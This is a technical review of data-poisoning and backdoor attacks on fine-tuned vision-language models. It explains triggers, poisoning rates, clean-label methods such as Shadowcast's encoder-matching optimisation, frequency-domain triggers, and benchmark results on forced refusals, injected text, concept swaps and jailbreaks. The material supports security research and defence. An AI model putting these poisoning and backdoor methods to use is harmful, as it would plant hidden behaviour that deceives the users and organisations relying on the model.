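# Harmful behaviour from poisoned task-specific fine-tuning of pre-trained multimodal models

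## How multimodal models are fine-tuned and how poisoned data gets in

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the finished machine learning model does something its owner does not want. Multimodal models handle images, sound or screens as well as text. Most companies build one by taking a pre-trained model, which a large developer has already trained on a very broad collection of data, and training it further on examples of one job, such as captioning photographs or drafting X-ray reports. This further training, called task-specific fine-tuning, gives attackers an opening because the examples often come from people the company has never met.

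Poisoning at this stage can be hard to notice. A poisoned model may describe ordinary photographs as well as an untampered one does, and give a false or dangerous answer only when a picture contains a chosen feature, such as a small coloured sticker. A company that tests such a model only on ordinary photographs will find nothing wrong. The chosen feature is called the trigger, and behaviour that the model has learned to show only when the trigger is present is called a backdoor.

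### The parts of the model

Most of the research concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists 65 works on attacks of all kinds, of which 58 involved images or video and 9 involved audio.

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that record what the picture contains. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted image together with the instruction and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If $I$ is the image, $x$ the instruction, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens and $\Psi$ all the model's weights, the model gives that answer the probability

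$$p_\Psi(y\mid x,I)=p_\Psi(y_1\mid x,I)\times p_\Psi(y_2\mid y_1,x,I)\times\cdots\times p_\Psi(y_T\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{T-1},x,I).$$

Each token depends on the image, the instruction and the tokens already written. Designs differ mainly in the projector. Some models use a single linear layer or a short stack of layers, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a larger module, the Q-Former, which compresses the image vectors before passing them on.

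Developers usually leave the vision encoder unchanged during fine-tuning and train the projector, the language model or both, according to *ProjLens* (2026), a study of how backdoors work inside VLMs. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, trains both the projector and the language model in most of its experiments. The image-captioning and question-answering experiments in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) train only the Q-Former. LoRA, which takes less compute, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

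Fine-tuning only part of a model can still implant a backdoor. *ProjLens* fine-tuned only the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM used in many of these experiments, on data with one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones. In tests of four harmful behaviours, the trigger produced the intended output between 82% and 98.3% of the time.

### The loss, and who controls which part of it

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on triplets of an image, an instruction and the answer the model should give. The loss for each triplet is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently assigns to that answer. The loss is about 0.1 for an answer with probability 0.9 and about 4.6 for an answer with probability 0.01. Training adjusts the weights, one batch of triplets at a time, to reduce the average loss. It doesn't check whether the answers are true, so if the dataset pairs a photograph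 of a dog with a refusal to answer, training makes a refusal more likely.

Now suppose that the $N$ samples consist of a clean set $D_c$ and a poisoned set $D_p$. The loss splits into two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Psi)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\underbrace{\sum_{(I,x,y)\in D_c}-\log p_\Psi(y\mid x,I)}_{\text{clean term}}\;+\;\lambda\underbrace{\sum_{(I',x',y')\in D_p}-\log p_\Psi(y'\mid x',I')}_{\text{poisoned term}}\Big]$$

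Here $I'$ and $x'$ are the image and instruction that the attacker supplies, with or without a trigger, and $y'$ is the answer the attacker wants. *BackdoorVLM* and *ProjLens* both give versions of this formula that use averages instead of sums. In ordinary training $\lambda$ is 1, so every sample counts the same.

Written as sums, the formula shows more clearly why a little poison can matter. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, the poisoned term has only 1% of the entries, but those entries start out large because a pre-trained model assigns the attacker's answers low probability. With the figures above, one poisoned answer at probability 0.01 adds as much to the loss as about 44 clean answers at probability 0.9. Training can reduce both terms together because the trigger distinguishes the poisoned inputs from the clean ones.

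A data-level attacker can only add samples, which form the entries of the poisoned term. Somebody else decides which parts of the model to train, for how long, and on what other data. A training-level attacker carries out the fine-tuning, or interferes with it, and hands over the finished model. This attacker can raise $\lambda$, replace the poisoned term with a different loss, or add terms that keep the model's ordinary answers stable. *FreqDoor* (2026) adds that such an attacker can alter the optimisation procedure, the projector, the vision encoder, or the whole model.

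The success rate of an attack whose designer chose the loss function tells us little about how well an attack would work if the attacker could only add, say, a hundred samples to someone else's dataset. *BackdoorVLM* criticises earlier papers for mixing these two situations, which makes their results hard to compare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker controls some of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters.

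### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Data poisoning is older than multimodal models. NIST dates the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated computer worm signatures, and 2008, against spam filters. Backdoors began with images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the method that later papers treat as standard, in which the attacker marks some training images with a trigger and gives them all a fixed output. Multimodal versions followed within a few years. *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) names Walmer and colleagues (2022) as an early example and cites work by Carlini and Terzis (2022) on models that learn to match images with captions.

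Poisoning can cause a wider range of harm in VLMs than in classifiers, which can only pick a wrong label from a fixed list. Because a VLM writes free text, poisoned samples can teach it to refuse requests, add an advertisement to a correct answer, misdescribe an object, or comply with a request it would normally turn down.

A backdoor attack works only if poisoned samples enter the training data and the trigger later appears in an input. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. However, if the trigger is an everyday object, the attacker does not have to supply the input, because a user can accidentally activate the backdoor by photographing that object.

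Poisoning without a trigger does not require anyone to tamper with the model's inputs after training. The attacker may want the model to fail on a few chosen inputs, which NIST calls targeted poisoning, or to perform badly in general. Such poisoning is harder to conceal, because if the harmful behaviour appears on ordinary inputs, an ordinary test that includes those inputs will expose it.

A human reviewer could easily spot some poisoned samples, such as a photograph of a dog paired with a refusal. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using only inputs paired with text that appears to match them. NIST defines it by the attacker's lack of control over the labels, which in a VLM dataset are the captions or answers. Clean-label poisoning can also include a trigger. *CBV* (2026), for example, uses image-generating models to build clean-label backdoor samples for VLMs.

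Other attacks change only the model's inputs during use, not its training data. Lu and colleagues computed a pattern that an attacker could stick over the camera of a VLM-based assistant. The model then answered most questions normally but produced a fixed threatening sentence when the question contained a chosen word. A patterned border, computed from just 40 images, had this effect on LLaVA-1.5 for 89.5% of test questions from a standard set. Lu and colleagues call this a backdoor because the attacker sets it up at one time and activates it at another. However, the attack does not change the model itself, so the harmful behaviour stops when the pattern is removed, whereas a poisoned model carries the behaviour in its weights and in every copy. Jailbreak prompts and instructions hidden in images also act on a model after training. Most published attacks are of this kind. Of the 65 works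 that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 11 target training.

### Routes in

Organisations fine-tune on other people's data mainly because they need so much of it. Every image needs a written answer, and a firm with plenty of images may have no staff to write the answers. *ProjLens* notes that VLM providers often turn to web crawling and outside labelling companies. A dishonest labeller controls the text but usually receives the images from the client, while an attacker who posts material online for a crawler to collect controls both.

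A more direct method is to publish a poisoned dataset. In the scenario that *CBV* studies, the attacker places one in a public repository and waits for people to download it. The attacker does not know which model they will train or how, and cannot influence the training, so this is purely data-level poisoning. The poisoned part can be small. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic in which 250 tampered documents were enough to open a backdoor in a large language model. A few hundred files, Anand adds, easily escape notice in a big, mixed collection. The study concerned language models, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to image-and-text data, but it suggests that a small percentage of poisoned data cannot be assumed to be harmless.

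Poisoned data can also enter through uploads to fine-tuning services. The customer sends data to a model vendor, which trains a model on it and returns the customised model or access to it. Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, give the example of a medical start-up that uploads radiology images and reports to obtain a diagnostic assistant. If an attacker has planted samples in the upload, the vendor's training installs the backdoor. The attacker may be the customer, who plans to deploy the model to other people, or someone who supplied the customer's data. In both cases, the vendor is the one in a position to defend against the attack.

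*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) also uses the term "fine-tuning as a service", but reverses the roles, so the attacker runs the whole fine-tuning pipeline and the customer is the victim. The term therefore refers to a data-level threat in Rong and colleagues' paper but a training-level threat in this one, and a defence against the first may be useless against the second.

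Customers can check a model from an untrusted supplier by comparing its weights with the official ones, because the vision encoders and language models inside open VLMs are public. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* therefore assumes that the attacker will tamper only with the parts that fine-tuning was supposed to change. The check is much less useful when the job legitimately included training the language model, since its weights will differ from the official ones whether or not anyone tampered with them.

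The supplier does not need the customer's data to plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* starts with models already fine-tuned on clean task data and adds a backdoor using data from elsewhere, assuming the attacker cannot see the original training set. The extra training used 3,000 image-text pairs, and each pass took about eight minutes. NIST also names outsourced training as a way to plant a backdoor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

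### Measuring the harm: an invented example

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a VLM to judge from photographs whether parcels are damaged. An attacker has supplied 100 of the 10,000 training samples, each pairing a photograph of a damaged parcel that has an orange sticker in view with the answer "no damage". The poisoning rate is 1% of all samples, or 1.01% if calculated relative to the 9,900 clean ones. The choice of denominator hardly matters here, but it does at high rates. *ProjLens* reports a rate of 10% relative to the clean samples, which is about 9.1% of the total.

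The insurer runs a clean test on 1,000 photographs without stickers, half of them showing damage. Somebody who knows about the attack also runs a triggered test on new photographs of the 500 damaged parcels, each with an orange sticker. The table gives made-up results for three models.

| Model | Correct on the clean test | "No damage" on damaged parcels, no sticker | "No damage" on damaged parcels, with sticker |
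|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before fine-tuning | 70.0% | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the 9,900 clean samples | 91.5% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuned on all 10,000 samples | 91.2% | 8.0% | 94.0% |

The attack success rate, the share of inputs meant to cause the harmful output that do cause it, is 94%. Clean performance, or ordinary accuracy, is 91.2%. This is 21.2 points higher than the original model's, because of the 9,900 good samples. Isolating the poison's effect requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The poisoned model scores 0.3 points lower than that model, a difference of three photographs in a thousand, which an insurer would put down to chance.

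The column without the sticker shows whether the model gives the harmful answer anyway. A model that answered "no damage" to every photograph would have an attack success rate of 100% without having a backdoor. In the example, the rate of harmful answers rises from 8% to 94% when the sticker appears, so the sticker is clearly causing the increase. The model trained on clean data is also tested on photographs with stickers, in case they merely cover up the dents, and its rate barely changes.

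Published studies do not always include these controls. *BackdoorVLM* uses the original model, before any fine-tuning, as its clean baseline. After poisoned fine-tuning, the caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, rises from 106 to about 126 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 38 to about 138 on Qwen2.5-VL, another open model. These gains should not be attributed to the poison, and the paper warns that the score shifts with the style of the answers. Comparison with this baseline also cannot show whether the poison or the fine-tuning lowered LLaVA-1.5's question-answering score from 76.7 to about 75.2. Fine-tuning is the more likely cause, because the score falls by about as much in runs where the attack failed completely.

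Every attack success rate should be reported with the rate without the trigger, because the success rate alone can overstate the trigger's effect. In the same benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 was trained to comply with harmful requests when an image contained a small patch. It then complied in 32.3% of cases with the patch and 26.1% without it, a difference of about six points. The original model had complied in 35.6% of cases, more than the poisoned model did even with the patch.

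Even if a poisoned model never gives the harmful output without the trigger, that output may have become more probable. *ProjLens* measured this probability as well as how often the output appears. In its refusal experiment, the attack's success rate on clean images was at or near zero, yet the probability of a refusal on those images rose from 13.3% in the original model to 50.9% in the poisoned one. *ProjLens* interprets this as a hidden bias towards the attacker's answer. That may be right, but because the comparison is with the original model, and the probability of the correct answer also rose, from 0.6% to 64.2%, some of the change could come from ordinary fine-tuning.

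### The real-world record

A limited search of news reports, web pages and research papers found no documented case of an attacker poisoning a multimodal model's fine-tuning data outside research. The search used general terms for data poisoning and did not cover incident databases. Even with a wider search, a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor that works as intended does not change ordinary test results, so the model's owner sees nothing to report.

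Attackers already distribute malware through shared models. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four samples of real malware found in models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. One opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer, and Hugging Face removed that model within two days. All four samples were malicious program code rather than behaviour learned from poisoned examples.

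*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's researchers planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the model. It also reports that Microsoft had not observed attackers using this method, which involves direct edits to a model's weights and not poisoned training data.

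## Captioning and visual question answering

In image captioning, a model describes a picture, and in visual question answering, it answers questions about one. Both tasks have large public datasets, so researchers can compare many attacks under the same conditions. *BackdoorVLM*, released in November 2025, covers 12 attack methods, five kinds of harmful behaviour and two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

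The benchmark's clean training set has 20,000 examples: captions from COCO (a collection of everyday photographs), question-and-answer pairs from the VQAv2 dataset, and longer dialogues about images. The main experiment adds roughly 200 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of about 1%. In this experiment, the attacker can change only the training data, so the models train on the mixture with the ordinary loss.

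### Five kinds of harmful behaviour

- In targeted refusal, the model declines a harmless request. Without the trigger it answered that a bird's belly was brown. With the trigger it replied that it could not follow the instruction.
- In malicious injection, the model answers the question and then adds a sentence of the attacker's choice. The benchmark uses a meaningless placeholder where a real attacker might put an advertisement.
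- In concept substitution, the model names one thing as another. The benchmark swaps "car" for "banana", so a question about a street scene produced the answer that a banana had stopped at a traffic light.
- In perceptual hijack, the model responds as if it had received a different picture. A question about a dog's appearance produced a description of the Mona Lisa.
- In a jailbreak, the model complies with a harmful request, such as one for weapon-making instructions, that it would normally refuse.

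An attack counts as successful if its output meets simple wording rules. A refusal must match the attacker's sentence exactly, and an injected sentence must come at the end of the answer. These rules measure how far the attacker controls the output, but not whether it would fool a user. A caption can count as a success even if it is unbelievable, such as one saying that a banana was waiting at a crossing.

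### Triggers in the question and in the image

Three of the attacks put the trigger in the text of the question, as a rare word, several rare words or an ordinary-looking sentence. Five put it in the image, and four put it in both. The table gives attack success rates for some of them, excluding jailbreaks.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Model | Refusal | Injection | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
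|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1% | LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 100% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| Rare word | 1% | Qwen2.5-VL | 99.9% | 100% | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| Small noise patch | 1% | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| Small noise patch | 1% | Qwen2.5-VL | 5.2% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 3.0% |
| Small noise patch | 5% | LLaVA-1.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| Cartoon blended over the image | 1% | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% | 93.8% |
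| Cartoon blended over the image | 1% | Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 29.9% | 36.3% | 72.2% |
| Rare word and noise patch | 1% | LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 99.2% | 77.5% | 98.7% |
| Rare word and noise patch | 1% | Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 99.9% | 38.8% | 98.5% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, all three text triggers produced refusals, injections and hijacks at least 97.6% of the time on both models. Without a trigger, the rate was 0.0%. The small patch almost always failed as a trigger.

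Image triggers can work at this rate if they cover more of the picture. A cartoon character blended faintly over the whole image worked well on LLaVA-1.5 but much less well on Qwen2.5-VL. *BackdoorVLM* suggests that a larger altered area makes the association easier to learn. Area can't be the whole explanation, because faint stripes across the entire image never exceeded 14% on refusal, injection or hijack.

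The patch became reliable for refusals and injections on LLaVA-1.5 with about 1,000 poisoned examples, a rate of 5%. It reached only 71.7% on concept substitution and 65.4% on hijack, so the benchmark's description of success at this rate as consistently high for all image triggers is too strong. Those two figures are also unstable, since a second experiment with apparently the same set-up, run to compare which parts of the model to train, gave 64.8% and 59.5%.

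At 1%, longer training made the patch effective for fixed-text behaviours, but the patch stayed unreliable for the more visual ones even after five passes over the data. An attacker who controls only the data does not choose the number of passes, so the same 200 examples might fail in one company's model and succeed in another's.

Concept substitution succeeded much less often than the other targets. No attack with 1% poisoning exceeded a 77.5% success rate, and the sentence trigger reached only 18.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. Substitution is probably harder because a refusal is the same string of tokens every time, whereas a substitution requires a new, otherwise sensible sentence with one word changed in the right place. Shadowcast, an attack that disguises pictures of one concept as another, scored 0%, but its designers intended it for related concepts, not unrelated ones such as cars and bananas.

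The substitution also appeared in answers to inputs without the trigger. When the trigger was a patch, LLaVA-1.5 made the swap in 17.1% of triggered cases and 11.2% of untriggered ones, so the patch accounts for only about six percentage points. This may be because, if the model can't detect the patch, training can still reduce the loss by giving "banana" some probability whenever the subject is a car. Poisoned examples make up a far larger share of the car examples than of the whole dataset, so that probability can become large enough to affect the answers.

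### When the trigger has two halves

*BackdoorVLM* trained models on triggers that combined text with an image element, then tested each half alone. When the trigger was a rare word plus a noise patch, LLaVA-1.5 refused 100% of the time with both halves or with the word alone, and never with the patch alone. The injection and hijack attacks followed the same pattern. The image half helped somewhat in concept substitution, where one attack's success rate rose from 47.7% with the text alone to 62.5% with both.

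The benchmark paper concludes that VLMs tie backdoors to language and largely ignore the image. Its main experiment only weakly supports this general claim. The training data contained no examples with only one half of the trigger, so a model could fit the data perfectly by responding to the word alone. Three of the four attacks also used a small patch as the image half, and the plain noise patch fails on its own at 1%. The benchmark did not pair a rare word with the blended cartoon, which would have been a fairer comparison.

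A supplementary experiment fixes the first problem by adding examples that pair half the trigger with a normal answer. The VL-Trojan attack then made LLaVA-1.5 refuse in 98.8% of cases with both halves and 9.3% with the text alone. Qwen2.5-VL refused in 93.6% of cases with the rare word and the patch together and 9.8% with the word alone, so the image half clearly mattered for both of these attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, however, the same word and patch produced refusals in 81.7% of cases together and 79.1% with the word alone, so the model had barely learned to require the patch. The text half alone still usually had more effect than the image half alone.

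In an earlier study, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found a similar imbalance. They split the trigger in two so that users would rarely activate it by accident. For image tasks, the halves were a common word in the question and a red square in the middle of the picture, and the training data included examples with only half the trigger from the start. The false-trigger rate, which is how often half the trigger produces the harmful output, stayed near 0% for the square alone but sometimes exceeded 60% for the word alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because the model can use the word's meaning, whereas the square has none.

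How much this matters depends on the product. In a chat assistant, anyone who can type a question can include a text trigger, so the backdoor works much like one in an ordinary language model. If a service captions uploaded photographs using its own fixed instruction, users cannot add a trigger word. The image-only results are the relevant ones for that service, and they are much less alarming at 1%.

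### Whether ordinary performance survives

In *BackdoorVLM*, question-answering scores fall by about 1.5 points on both models after poisoned fine-tuning. The drop is measured against the models before any fine-tuning, so it cannot be attributed to the poison rather than to fine-tuning itself.

Scores also vary between runs that share the same clean data. At a 5% poisoning rate on LLaVA-1.5, models trained with the patch scored about 74.3 and models trained with the blended cartoon about 76.1. That gap is larger than the drop from the baseline.

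Caption scores rise instead, because fine-tuning on data that includes COCO captions teaches the model the short style that scores well on the benchmark. The benchmark uses COCO photographs and the CIDEr metric, which compares the phrases in a model's caption with those in human captions of the same image and gives more weight to phrases that are uncommon across the dataset. If the human captions are close to "a man riding a wave on a surfboard", a general-purpose model that writes three accurate sentences about the spray, the wetsuit and the weather might score badly because few of its phrases match.

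The same thing happens in other experiments. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, by Liang, Liang and colleagues, reports that instruction tuning raised another model's COCO score from 74 to 87. Such a rise can hide damage. If poison lowered a model's score by five points while the change of style raised it by twenty, the model would still score higher than the original.

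In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison, testing poisoned versions of LLaVA-1.6 against one fine-tuned on clean data. On GQA, a question-answering test, the clean model scored 60.18 and two poisoned models scored 60.12 and 60.45. On MME, a broader test, the poisoned models scored higher on perception (about 1,360, against 1,336 for the clean model) but lower on cognition (305 and 308, against 316). These small, mixed differences are good evidence that a captioning backdoor need not noticeably reduce a model's abilities.

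Huang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by less than 1.2% at a 10% poisoning rate. But for one of their two image datasets, they measured accuracy with MMLU, a text-only multiple-choice exam that can't show whether the model became worse at understanding pictures.

### Poisoning rates and numbers of examples

Poisoning rates from different studies are hard to compare because the datasets differ in size. A 1% rate is about 200 poisoned examples in *BackdoorVLM*, but 800 examples with the full trigger in the study by Huang and colleagues, who trained on 80,000 examples.

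At that rate, their attack on the question-answering dataset succeeded 89.0% of the time on a model built from LLaMA-7B. At 5%, it succeeded 95.7% of the time, and the false-trigger rate for the word alone changed more, falling from 21.9% to 6.0%. At 10%, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on both datasets and both models, with false-trigger rates below 10%.

The attacker altered three times as much data as those percentages suggest, because each set of full-trigger examples came with two equally large sets of half-trigger examples, one for the word and one for the square. At the 10% rate, that makes 24,000 altered examples. This was feasible in the study, which assumes an attacker who controls both the data and the training, but an outsider contributing to somebody else's dataset would have trouble supplying so many.

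Huang and colleagues also conclude that larger models need more poison, but they tested this only on text. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 96.5% at a 3% poisoning rate, 50.3% at 5% and 100% at 10%. These results are so erratic that it would be unwise to assume size protects a model.

The lowest poisoning rate comes from Liang and colleagues, whose abstract reports 97% success at 0.2%. The dataset in that experiment had 350,000 examples, so 0.2% is 700, more than three times the number *BackdoorVLM* used at 1%. The result is still worrying, since 700 poisoned examples would be hard to find among 350,000. But it does not show that the paper's new attack is unusually efficient, because older attacks in the same experiment also reached up to 97%.

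Text triggers can also fail at low poisoning rates. In a separate experiment by Liang and colleagues, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, one six-character text trigger worked 4.8% of the time, while another of the same length, made of unusual symbols, worked more than 99% of the time. They think the symbols stood out because they are rare in ordinary training data.

### When the training pictures differ from the users' pictures

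An attacker often does not know what kind of images a model will receive after training. Liang and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the style of the training data. An image generator redrew the training pictures in an expressionist or realist style, and language models shortened or lengthened the questions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned the OpenFlamingo model with 5% of the training data poisoned and tested it on ordinary photographs.

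They summarise the effect with a measure called ASR-G. When the shift reduces success, the reported values correspond to

$$\text{ASR-G}=\frac{\text{success rate after training on shifted data}}{\text{success rate after training on unshifted data}},$$

with a maximum of 1. (The formula printed in the paper has its subtraction the wrong way round and would give 1 whenever success fell.)

The small patch worked on only 7.7% of COCO photographs after training on expressionist pictures and 14.3% after training on realist ones. The blended cartoon worked on more than 98% in both cases. A third trigger, which altered the low frequencies of each image, worked on 51.5% after expressionist training and 1.0% after realist training. Changes to the style of the answers, by contrast, usually made attacks more successful.

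However, a complete mismatch between training and use is an extreme case. When the researchers mixed redrawn pictures with original ones, the patch kept a high success rate until about 90% of the pictures were redrawn. A company that fine-tunes on data even partly resembling its users' photographs cannot rely on a difference in style to protect it.

Liang and colleagues used these results to design MABA, an attack that puts a conspicuous shape over the parts of the picture that matter most for the correct answer. Covering this evidence is meant to give the trigger more influence. Averaged over three models and two styles, ASR-G rose from 0.318 for the plain patch to 0.682 for MABA. The paper calls this a 36.4% improvement, but the figure is the difference between two ratios, not a gain of 36.4 points in attack success. The blended cartoon scored higher, at 0.986, but it alters the whole picture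 and is easier to notice. In one of the two styles, MABA scored only 0.21 on BLIP-2, against 0.94 for the plain patch.

### Keeping the rest of the caption accurate

A caption that consists only of an attacker's slogan is easy to notice. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* presents two early training-level attacks that tried to insert the attacker's text into a caption that still described the picture. For example, a triggered photograph of a dog on a beach would produce a caption about the dog and the beach that also included the attacker's sentence.

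TrojVLM adds a semantic preservation term to the loss to keep the output coherent and faithful to the image. VLOOD, which does not need the model's original training data, adds one term that preserves normal behaviour on clean inputs and another that keeps triggered captions consistent with the image. It also adjusts the weights of its loss terms during training. An attacker who can only poison the data could not make these changes to the training process.

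Ordinary poisoned data may be enough for a similar result, since the text triggers in *BackdoorVLM* produced the injected sentence almost every time. But the benchmark's rule checks only the ending of the answer, not whether the rest was accurate, so it can't show how much the extra terms help.

The inserted sentence leaves these attacks vulnerable to filtering even when the rest of the output is correct. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) adapted a text filter that repeatedly removes words making a sentence improbable. The filter cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

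Tran and Nguyen's own attack avoids fixed text. When an image contains the trigger, a faint layer of visual noise, the model answers a hidden question chosen by the attacker instead of the user's question. In the main question-answering experiment, the hidden question was which colours were most prominent. The answer therefore changes from picture to picture and reads naturally, so the filter removed nothing. They give the hypothetical example of a driving system that should identify the closest object but identifies the second closest.

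Training uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns to answer the hidden question about triggered pictures. The student receives the user's question with the same pictures and learns to give the hidden question's answer. Extra loss terms train the student to attend to the same parts of the image as the teacher and to assign similar probabilities to each token.

The paper's "attack success rate" measures how similar the output is to a reference answer, not how often attacks succeed, so it is not comparable with the rates above. It was 20.4 for captions on the Flickr8k dataset, but a separate check of whether the captions carried out the hidden task gave 100% for *Phantasia* and for every method it was compared with.

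A simple method that just fine-tuned the model on clean and poisoned pairs had similarity scores of 52.9 and 72.7 on two question-answering datasets, against 55.2 and 73.1 for *Phantasia*. Most of the effect thus seems to come from the choice of poisoned answers, which an attacker who can only alter the training data also controls. A realistic quantity of poison remains untested, because the *Phantasia* training set had one poisoned example for every clean one.

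### Choosing the harmful output after training

In the attacks so far, the attacker decides before training what the model will say or which hidden question it will answer. Lin and colleagues removed that restriction with an attack that needs only data-level access. Each poisoned example is a photograph with a small, unrelated picture pasted into one corner, and its caption describes the small picture. The examples use many different small pictures, so the model learns a general rule to describe whatever appears in the corner. The attacker can later obtain a false caption by pasting in a picture of whatever the caption should mention.

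A small, visible picture in the corner would reveal the attack, so Lin and colleagues computed faint noise, or a patch with no recognisable content, that a public vision encoder represents in nearly the same way as the picture. This step does not require access to the poisoned model.

The researchers tested target captions that had played no part in the poisoning, and counted an attack as successful when the output was close enough in meaning to the target. On LLaVA-1.6 and Flickr8k photographs, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time with the visible picture, 87.7% with the unrecognisable patch, and 86.0% with the stronger of two levels of noise. Two older attacks that can learn several targets, one of them an extended version of TrojVLM, scored 0% on a target that was not used in training.

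The visible picture's 92.0% success rate overstates the effect of the backdoor, because a model fine-tuned on clean data also gave the target caption in 43.3% of cases by describing the picture in the corner. For the disguised triggers, the clean model's rate was 2% or less, so nearly all of their success comes from the poisoning.

The attack also worked on Qwen3-VL, a newer model than the two in *BackdoorVLM*. On Flickr8k, the unrecognisable patch succeeded 84.3% of the time and the stronger noise 77.7%. These rates are a little lower than those on LLaVA-1.6, but too high to suggest that the newer model resists this kind of poisoning.

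In a final test, the researchers used an image generator to make a picture for each of 200 captions, then computed trigger patches from those pictures. The patches succeeded 89.2% of the time. An attacker would therefore need only a sentence to start from, and could change the false caption without altering the training data again.

### Triggers hidden in an image's frequencies

*FreqDoor* (2026) hides the trigger in a different representation of the image. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The phases carry most of the information about shapes and their positions, so *FreqDoor* leaves them alone. Within a chosen band of frequencies, it mixes the clean picture's amplitudes $A_{\text{clean}}$ with those of another picture,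 $A_{\text{source}}$:

$$A_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)A_{\text{clean}}+\alpha A_{\text{source}}.$$

Increasing $\alpha$ strengthens the trigger but makes the change easier to see. Converting the result back into an ordinary picture spreads the change across the whole image, so there is no patch for a reviewer to find.

When triggered, the models insert the attacker's text into an otherwise sensible answer. On Flickr8k captions, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on BLIP-2, 99.8% on InstructBLIP and 98.4% on LLaVA. On question answering, the rates were 99.6%, 92.4% and 79.6%, in the same order. The attack changes the training itself, adding a loss term to protect ordinary answers, so these figures do not show what poisoned data alone would achieve.

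These results do cast doubt on one explanation in *BackdoorVLM*, which attributes the failure of its stripe pattern at a 1% poisoning rate to the models' robustness against frequency-based triggers. The benchmark's own results at 5% also cast doubt on it. With about 1,000 poisoned examples instead of 200, the stripes produced refusals on LLaVA-1.5 98.8% of the time and injected sentences 99.8% of the time.

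## False descriptions from correctly matched training pairs

A poisoned model can also give false answers to ordinary users about ordinary photographs, without the trigger in the question or picture that the backdoors described so far require. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trained models to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden and to call hamburgers healthy. Every poisoned training pair was a picture with text that correctly described it.

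### How a correct caption can teach a false answer

The attack relies on a difference between what people see in a picture and what the vision encoder records. Small changes to the pixels, too faint for a person to notice, can change the encoder's vectors a great deal. The Trump and Biden task works as follows:

1. The attacker takes a photograph of Biden and a text that describes it and names him.
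2. The attacker alters the pixels slightly, so that the encoder's vectors for this photograph come close to its vectors for a photograph of Trump. To a person, the picture still shows Biden.
3. The altered photograph and its text enter the fine-tuning data. A reviewer sees Biden with a caption about Biden.
4. During training, the language model receives vectors that resemble those of Trump, together with a text that names Biden. Reducing the loss makes "Biden" a more likely answer to such vectors.
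5. A user later uploads an unaltered photograph of Trump. The encoder produces the same kind of vectors, and the model answers "Biden".

Let $x_d$ be the photograph of Biden, $x_o$ the photograph of Trump and $F$ the vision encoder. The attacker looks for the altered picture $x_p$ that solves

$$\min_{x_p}\;\lVert F(x_p)-F(x_o)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x_p-x_d\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

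The encoder's output for the altered picture should be as close as possible to its output for the photograph of Trump, but no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Xu and colleagues set this limit at about 3% of the full range.

The attack is simplest if the encoder does not change during fine-tuning. The standard procedure for LLaVA-1.5 freezes the encoder, so the altered pictures produce the same vectors in the victim's training run as on the attacker's computer. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder but no control over the training, so this is a data-level attack.

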